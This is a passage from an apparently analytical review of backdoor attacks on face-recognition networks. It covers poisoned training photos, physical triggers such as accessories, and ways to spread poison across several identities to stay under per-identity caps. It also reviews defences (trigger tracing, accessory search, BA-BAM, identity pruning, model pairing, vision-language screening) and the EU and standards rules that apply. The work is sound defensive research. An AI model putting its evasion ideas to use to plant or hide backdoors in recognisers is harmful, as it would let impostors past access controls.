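This is by far the best result on the Wenger photos, but it isn't a fair comparison with the four earlier defences, which have to find a trigger that nobody has seen yet. The method can't prevent the first intrusion. That intrusion may go unnoticed for a long time, so the system has to keep the photo taken at the door in case someone investigates later. A company that bought a finished network can't use the method without the supplier's training data. The method also can't trace a backdoor that an attacker put directly into the weights, an attack that Shan and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

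It could be very useful, though, to a company that trains its own classifier. If the company records where each photo came from, it might be able to use the result to trace the poisoned photos to the supplier or employee who added them, and it could remove those photos and retrain. The risk of being identified might also deter an insider.

### Searching a wardrobe of possible triggers

A buyer who has only the network and some clean photos could instead look for accessories that might be triggers. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, observe that methods such as Neural Cleanse reconstruct a small patch or a noise pattern that nobody could wear, so they collected pictures of 50 accessories from the internet: sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in various colours.

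The search first runs an optimisation much like Neural Cleanse, with an extra term that favours patterns with few edges, to produce a rough coloured shape that makes the network give a chosen name. It then moves and resizes each accessory to fit that shape as closely as possible, pastes it onto clean photos and counts how many of them the network gives that name. It ranks the accessories by this count, highest first. A brute-force search, used for comparison, skips the rough shape and tries every accessory at many positions and sizes.

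The researchers backdoored 50 networks with one accessory each and ten more with a pair that had to appear together, such as a hat and a bow tie. The defender's pictures showed similar accessories but never the exact one the attacker used. In the table, a search succeeds if an accessory of the right type and colour is among the first five on its list. The last two columns give the average share of photos on which the best accessory fooled the network.

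| Trigger and candidates | Top five, two-stage | Top five, brute force | Photos fooled, two-stage | Photos fooled, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% | 94% | 91% |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | 68% | 38% | 96% | 90% |
| Two accessories | 20% | 0% | 89% | 49% |

The rough shape helps most when there are many candidate accessories or when two must appear together. When the trigger is a single accessory from a short list, trying every candidate finds one that activates the backdoor almost as often. A buyer who is only deciding whether to reject the network may not need to know whether the trigger was a red hat or an orange one.

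Rejecting only the backdoored networks is harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored ones and half of the clean ones. At those rates, if one network in 100 on the market had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. Raj and colleagues suggest that many false alarms reveal real weaknesses that nobody planted, and they may be right. A hat that makes most people look like one employee is a security problem even if nobody intended it. But the method searches for a trigger for each of the 1,283 people the networks had to distinguish, so even a good network has many chances to fail on one of them.

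All the triggers in this study were digital, although people could wear the accessories. The researchers blended pictures of the accessories into 500 training images for each network, and the search tests its candidates by pasting them into image files. It is an open question whether the search could identify an accessory from a backdoor trained on photographs of people wearing it. An attacker who knows about the list of candidates could also choose something that isn't on it, such as an unusual scarf, so the buyer would have to keep adding accessories.

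### How many defences reach a real door?

The table brings these tests together. Its last column shows whether the attacker changed the attack in response to the defence.

| Defence | Level of evidence | Recogniser | Result | Attacker adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (Wenger and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Flagged 0–60% of backdoored networks | No |
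| Activation Clustering (Wenger and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Found 41–54% of poisoned photos, flagged 58–74% of clean ones | No |
| Spectral Signatures (Wenger and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Found 41–45% of poisoned photos, attack almost unaffected | No |
| STRIP (Wenger and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Caught 11–41% of triggered photos | No |
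| Spectral Signatures (Dao and colleagues) | Digital noise in training, photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Stopped the attack on one pair of people | No |
| Activation Clustering, SPECTRE, SCAN (Dao and colleagues) | Digital noise in training, photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Attack unaffected | No |
| STRIP, IBD-PSC, frequency-based detection (Dao and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Caught no triggered photos | No |
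| Cognitive Distillation (Dao and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Caught 80% of triggered photos, rejected 65% of ordinary ones | No |
| Removing photos similar to the trigger (Dao and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Attack success fell from 62% to 6% | No |
| Tracing a known attack (Shan and colleagues) | Photographed trigger | Closed-set, 10 people | Found 97.1% of poisoned photos | Yes, in the study as a whole |
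| Searching a list of accessories (Raj and colleagues) | Digital trigger | Closed-set, 1,283 people | Right accessory in top five for 74% of networks, half of clean networks flagged | No |

Eleven defences have been tested against photographed triggers, counting those tested on both photo collections once. None of them was tested on live captures. Other tests may exist, but the closest candidates are incomplete. The bandana video by Wenger and colleagues tested only the attack. *Light Can Hack Your Face!* evaluates existing defences against its flickering lamp and calls for better ones, but it describes no liveness check in its phone experiments, so they didn't test a complete system.

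Ordinary liveness checks are the only defence tested against physical triggers in a complete system, and both the sticky note and FIBA's printed patterns often got past them.

Attackers can study published defences and adapt to them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who adapt, and note that older filters and trigger searches work best against a reusable patch. Shan and colleagues tried four countermeasures against their own method, and the most effective one lowered its precision and recall by less than 4%. That figure covers all their experiments, most of which used digital triggers. The lack of adaptive testing matters less for the defences that failed, since those attacks succeeded without adapting. It matters a great deal for Spectral Signatures, the only filter in these tests that stopped an attack without being given an example of the trigger.

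The methods would also need changes to work on an open-set door system. Neural Cleanse and the accessory search go through a list of names, and STRIP measures how uncertain the network is between names, but an embedding network doesn't output names. A company could use its enrolled templates in place of names, or search for a pattern that makes strangers match each other. The two training-data filters could run at the supplier, where the photos still have labels. But with tens of thousands of people in the training data, even a low false-alarm rate would flag a very large number of clean photos for the supplier to check.

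## What other defences exist, and how far have they been tested?

Developers who train an open-set network can limit the number of photos under each name, which is much simpler than running a filter over millions of photos.

### Capping the photos under each name

Le Roux and colleagues base their advice to use many identities and cap the photos of each on their poisoning-rate experiment, in which the patch backdoor worked at a rate of 0.05% and failed at 0.01%. If an attacker files all the poisoned photos under one name, a cap of $c$ photos in a dataset of $N$ photos limits the poisoning rate to

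$$\beta \le \frac{c}{N}$$

To keep the rate at or below 0.01%, the dataset must have at least 10,000 times as many photos as the cap allows per person. MS1MV2, with about 5.8 million photos, can therefore have a cap of about 580. CASIA-WebFace, another common training set, has almost 500,000 photos of just over 10,000 people. Its cap would have to be about 50, close to the average number of photos per person, so the developer would lose a large part of the data. A cap of 500 on CASIA-WebFace would allow a rate of 0.1%, at which the attack on MS1MV2 succeeded 96–99% of the time.

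This calculation assumes that the rate of poisoned photos matters rather than their number, but the experiment did not establish which does. If the number matters, a cap of 500 would be strict enough for both datasets.

A cap also relies on the attacker putting the poisoned photos under one name. The shuffled-name attack by Le Roux and colleagues spread them across the whole dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that comes to three or four per person, which no cap would prevent. But the backdoor was much weaker in a complete system. The table shows how often MobileFaceNet matched different people whose triggered faces had passed detection and the liveness check.

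| Trigger | Poison under one name | Names shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.8% | 2.4% |
| Patterned mask | 97.9% | 61.4% |
| Wave | 95.3% | 55.7% |

Le Roux and colleagues describe the survival rates of the two kinds of attack as comparable, but the rates for the patch are 19.8% and 0.5%.

An attacker might do better with a compromise, such as ten names with 290 poisoned photos each. The total of 2,900 is the smallest number that worked under one name, and each name stays below a cap of 500 photos. Because a triggered photo could have any of the ten names, the network would probably place all triggered faces somewhere between the ten class vectors. They would then resemble each other, which is all an All-to-One attack needs. The voice network that linked one click to a group of 20 victims behaved similarly, but whether this works on faces is an open question.

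### Adding noise to suspicious photos

A developer can also screen the photos before training. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* proposes BA-BAM, which adds random noise to suspicious photos instead of deleting them, so a small dataset keeps all its photos. BA-BAM works only on training data and does not check photos submitted later for recognition.

The researchers tested the defence against a clean-label attack. The attacker changes a photo of Anna almost invisibly, until a network's internal features for it resemble those for a photo of Ben with a patch on his face. If the training data contains enough of these altered photos under Anna's name, the network identifies Ben as Anna whenever he wears the patch.

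BA-BAM first uses a separate network, trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean pictures, to flag suspicious photos. It then adds noise to each flagged photo $x$ on a scale of

$$b = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\|x-\bar x\|}{\max_j\|x_j-\bar x\|}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all photos $x_j$ under the same name. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the overall level, and a smaller value means more noise. Photos far from the average get the most. The researchers expect poisoned photos to be far from it, so a clean photo that BA-BAM flags by mistake should suffer less.

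The researchers also tested a simpler defence, adding noise to all of the victim's photos. This cut the attack's success rate to 0%, but it also cut the accuracy of a two-class recogniser to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

With selective noise, the reported attack success rate was at most 20% and the reported accuracy loss at most 2.4%. The tests used photos of public figures, with George W. Bush as the victim and Colin Powell as the attacker, and software added the patch to the photos. One classifier only had to tell Bush from everyone else, and another had to distinguish 12 people.

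Even without a patch, clean networks misidentified Powell as Bush in 21% of photos in the 12-person test and 31% in the two-class test. BA-BAM therefore seems to have removed most of the backdoor's effect. But no operator would install a recogniser that makes so many mistakes, and the result may not carry over to an accurate one.

The researchers also deliberately chose the most vulnerable of four network designs, AlexNet, on which the undefended attack always succeeded. When the developer retrained all the layers, the undefended attack succeeded only 6–13% of the time on the other three designs, so choosing one of them gave better protection than using BA-BAM on AlexNet. With the pretrained layers frozen, the attack succeeded on those three 29–76% of the time.

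The flagging network was more than 99% accurate on face photos, even when it was trained on pictures without faces. It had evidently learned to recognise traces left by the poisoning method, but the same method produced the poisoned pictures in both training and testing. A photo of Ben in real glasses has no such traces, so the tests give no reason to think BA-BAM would flag it. The researchers also chose the noise level by treating photos they already knew were poisoned, which assumes perfect detection.

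### Removing the people a network learns fastest

Le Roux and colleagues' *Early Identity Pruning* method works during training and needs no examples of poisoned data. They developed it after noticing that faces with the trigger usually begin to match before ordinary identities do.

The software counts how often the network predicts the right name for each person. Every 500 batches, it deletes the person with the highest accuracy from the dataset and resets the counts, until it has deleted ten people. At 1,024 photos per batch, this takes about 5.1 million photos, slightly less than one pass through MS1MV2.

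Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a network learns low-frequency triggers (gradual changes in brightness), such as the patch, faster than the high-frequency features of faces (fine detail). This explanation is odd because the patch is made of random pixels, so it is almost all fine detail. The explanation would fit the smooth wave better.

Repetition may be a simpler explanation. At the experiments' usual poisoning rate of 5%, the network trains on about 26,000 poisoned photos in the first 500 batches, all with the same name and the same patch, but only about six photos of the average person. Even at a rate of 0.05%, it would train on about 250 poisoned photos.

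The researchers tested the method on five network designs. The attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000, so the poisoned identity must have been among the first six that the software deleted. The networks recognised ordinary faces about as well as normally trained networks did. Deleting nine unpoisoned identities with an average number of photos would remove only about 600 of the 5.8 million photos.

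The algorithm printed in the paper needs correcting before it is implemented. Its deletion step uses "arg min", which selects the person with the *lowest* accuracy, but the comment above it and the text both describe removing the best-predicted person. Early in training, the network probably gets every photo of thousands of ordinary people wrong, so the printed version would delete ten of them and leave the backdoor in place.

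The patch is the only trigger that Le Roux and colleagues name in connection with this defence, and software drew it. The method also relies on several conditions that an attacker or an ordinary developer could change:

- The training has to start from scratch. A developer who starts with a clean pretrained network already has high accuracy on ordinary people, so the poisoned identity may not stand out. The main attacks in the same paper started this way.
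- The poison has to be under few names. With shuffled names, no single person becomes unusually easy to predict, so the method has the same blind spot as a cap.
- The dataset has to be large. A company that trains a classifier on 50 employees can't delete ten of them.

Small samples could also cause the defence to delete the wrong identity. An ordinary person may appear only a few times between deletions, and three correct answers out of three give an accuracy of 100%. As the network improves, more people will reach that score by chance and could be deleted instead of the poisoned identity. Requiring a minimum number of photos before considering anyone for deletion would probably help.

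### Comparing two networks

A company that buys a finished network can't use any of these methods. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) proposes running two networks side by side and rejecting pictures on which they disagree. The company prepares the pair before deployment, and it then checks every picture the system receives.

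Two networks normally use different embedding spaces, so the company can't compare their outputs directly. Earlier research found that a simple linear operation can approximately convert one face network's embeddings into another's. The method therefore trains a single layer to translate the *probe* network's embedding $e_{\text{prb}}$ into the space of the *reference* network, and measures the agreement:

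$$\text{score} = S\big(We_{\text{prb}} + c,\; e_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is cosine similarity, and the layer learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ from clean photos. Training needs about 13,000 unlabelled photos and takes a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

Suppose the reference network represents Anna as (1, 0) and Ben as (0, 1), while the probe network represents Anna as (0, 1) and Ben as (1, 0). The translation layer swaps the two entries. When Ben wears the trigger, a backdoored probe network produces Anna's embedding, (0, 1), which the translation layer turns into (1, 0). The clean reference network still produces (0, 1) for Ben, so the score is 0 and the system rejects the picture.

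Unnervik and colleagues planted One-to-One backdoors in copies of FaceNet. They used software to add a trigger to images of faces, either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face. The small square was difficult to learn, and its average success rate was only 39%. The researchers kept the networks that scored at least 80% on both the attack and three measures of ordinary accuracy, which left 23 with the large trigger and six with the small one.

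They then paired these networks with each other, with a clean FaceNet or with InsightFace, a stronger off-the-shelf recogniser. The table shows the share of triggered photos that each pair missed when the threshold was set to reject 1% or 5% of ordinary photos.

| Reference and probe | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both backdoored FaceNets | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
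| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet, backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace, backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |

When set to reject 1% of ordinary photos, the pairs missed 22% of triggered photos on average. At 5%, they missed few, but a door with 1,000 entries a day would have about 50 false alarms. At 0.1%, they missed between 14% and 91%, which Unnervik and colleagues consider unusable.

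Some of the detections at the 5% setting may have little to do with a backdoor. Pairs of clean networks also flagged 13–31% of the photos with triggers at that setting, compared with 0–4% at the 1% setting. Covering a cheek apparently makes the outputs of two clean networks differ more, so the system might refuse entry to an employee with a large plaster there.

The number of missed photos may also overstate the danger. A triggered photo counts as missed whenever the two networks agree, even if the backdoor failed and Ben is still recognised as himself. Networks were included if their attack success rate was at least 80%, so some of the missed photos were probably harmless. The share of triggered photos that both pass the check and match the victim would be a more useful figure.

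Le Roux and colleagues say that the method needs at least one network known to be clean. The first row of the table contradicts this, since pairs in which both networks had backdoors did about as well as some of the others, but the two backdoors in each pair were different. Two networks with the same trigger, impostor and victim would both identify Ben as Anna. Unnervik and colleagues consider it difficult for an attacker to give both networks the same backdoor, especially if they come from different suppliers. It might be easier if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, so buyers have reason to ask about the training data too.

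Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work against All-to-One attacks too, but they didn't test it. This seems plausible because, if Carl enrols with the trigger, a backdoored network moves his embedding to the reserved region while a clean one doesn't. Comparing the two networks could therefore reveal the disagreement at enrolment and again when Ben arrives.

Running two networks takes more computing power, and a low score doesn't show which one has the backdoor. The weaker network also limits the accuracy of the pair. A company that already runs two networks could instead store two templates per person and admit only people whom both networks accept. This simpler rule would also stop Ben unless both networks were fooled, but it would reject more genuine users. Unnervik and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. One advantage of their method is that it saves the suspicious picture,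 which probably contains the trigger, and indicates which two people are involved.

### Asking vision-language models

A *vision-language model* can answer written questions about a picture. *From Detection to Correction* uses five of them in a system called TrueBiometric, which checks both the training photos and the pictures taken at the door. Each model gets the same prompt to look for signs of a trigger, such as stickers, grainy textures, unnatural makeup, or hats and glasses that look digitally inserted. If at least three of the five flag a picture as suspicious, TrueBiometric treats it as poisoned.

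The researchers tested 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of objects and animals. The table gives the results for the faces.

| Model | PubFig: poisoned found | PubFig: clean flagged | LFW: poisoned found | LFW: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 17 of 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 22 of 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 10 | 43 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 6 of 83 |
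| o4-mini-high | 10 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 83 |
| Majority vote | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |

The vote found every poisoned picture, but the test included only 27 faces. If the pictures were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on faces, so the vote only added false alarms here. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may perform differently.

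None of the triggers were real objects. In one attack, software blended a preset makeup pattern into parts of the face. The other was the nearly invisible attack that BA-BAM was built for. The prompt mentions hats and glasses, but neither attack used them. This matters because the prompt covers objects that look inserted and makeup that looks unnatural, and Ben's real glasses wouldn't look inserted. If the models flagged every pair of glasses, they would also flag a large share of honest employees.

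Checking a large dataset this way would also be laborious. MS1MV2 would require about 29 million answers from five models, and at false-alarm rates of 1.2–5.6%, the check would flag some 70,000 to 320,000 clean photos. In the experiment, the researchers read the answers by hand. They also used commercial services, and an operator who did the same would have to send photos of people's faces to outside companies, which privacy rules might not allow.

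### Why the correction step doesn't prove much

TrueBiometric doesn't delete a flagged picture. It changes the pixels of the picture $x$ until a classifier $f$, trained only on clean data, gives the true name $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. This is the usual method for making adversarial examples, except that the change is chosen to produce the right answer instead of a wrong one.

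The researchers report that the method corrected every poisoned picture. However, with a large enough $\varepsilon$, such a method can make a classifier give almost any name to almost any picture, so this result doesn't show that the trigger has gone. For the two face collections, $\varepsilon$ was 55% and 66% of the full brightness range, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 22% and 33% respectively. By comparison, the attack by Dao and colleagues limited the noise to about 6%. A better test would be to train a new network on the corrected photos and check whether the trigger still activates a backdoor.

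The method also needs information that the defender often lacks. The correction uses a classifier trained on clean data, but the researchers assume in their threat model that the defender has no verified clean dataset. If training photos are falsely labelled, the "true" name is wrong, and the correction would make a photo of Ben look more like Anna.

The problem is worse at the door, because the true name is what the system is trying to find out. Suppose Ben wears the trigger and enters Anna's employee number. If the software uses the claimed name as $y$, it will alter his picture until the classifier recognises it as Anna. An operator could avoid this by using only the detection step and asking anyone it flags to take another picture or see a guard.

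### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Those categories cover most of the attacks on training data and purchased networks described so far, but the article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or require a particular defence.

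It also applies to only some biometric systems. The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, which would include a police watchlist, but excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. This excludes phone unlocking and a door that compares Anna's face with the template on her card. A door that searches all staff templates is less clear, but it may not count as remote identification, because the Act defines that as working without people's active involvement and Anna deliberately looks at the camera.

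*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties. They will now apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

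NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance. For backdoors, it discusses cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting or repairing the finished network, along with the limits of each. It also recommends checking downloaded data against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A matching hash shows that nobody has replaced a photo since the supplier published the hash, but it doesn't help if the supplier's original was already poisoned.

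Liveness checks have an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107. Unnervik and colleagues cite its definition of a presentation attack as a presentation to the sensor that aims to interfere with the system. Ben in his trigger glasses arguably meets that definition, but the standard covers only what happens at the sensor, not tampering with the training data. Its tests measure how often chosen fakes, such as printed photos and masks, pass as genuine, and how often the check rejects real people. A laboratory that doesn't know the trigger can't include it among the fakes.

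Unnervik and colleagues add that a trigger may be a moustache or a facial expression, which a liveness check is not designed to reject. If the check itself has a backdoor, an ordinary test could mislead a buyer. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, the liveness check AENet had an equal error rate of 2.8% when clean and 2.2% with a backdoor triggered by glasses. The backdoored version accepted every fake wearing the glasses, but a buyer who compared the two versions only on ordinary fakes would have chosen it because of its lower error rate.
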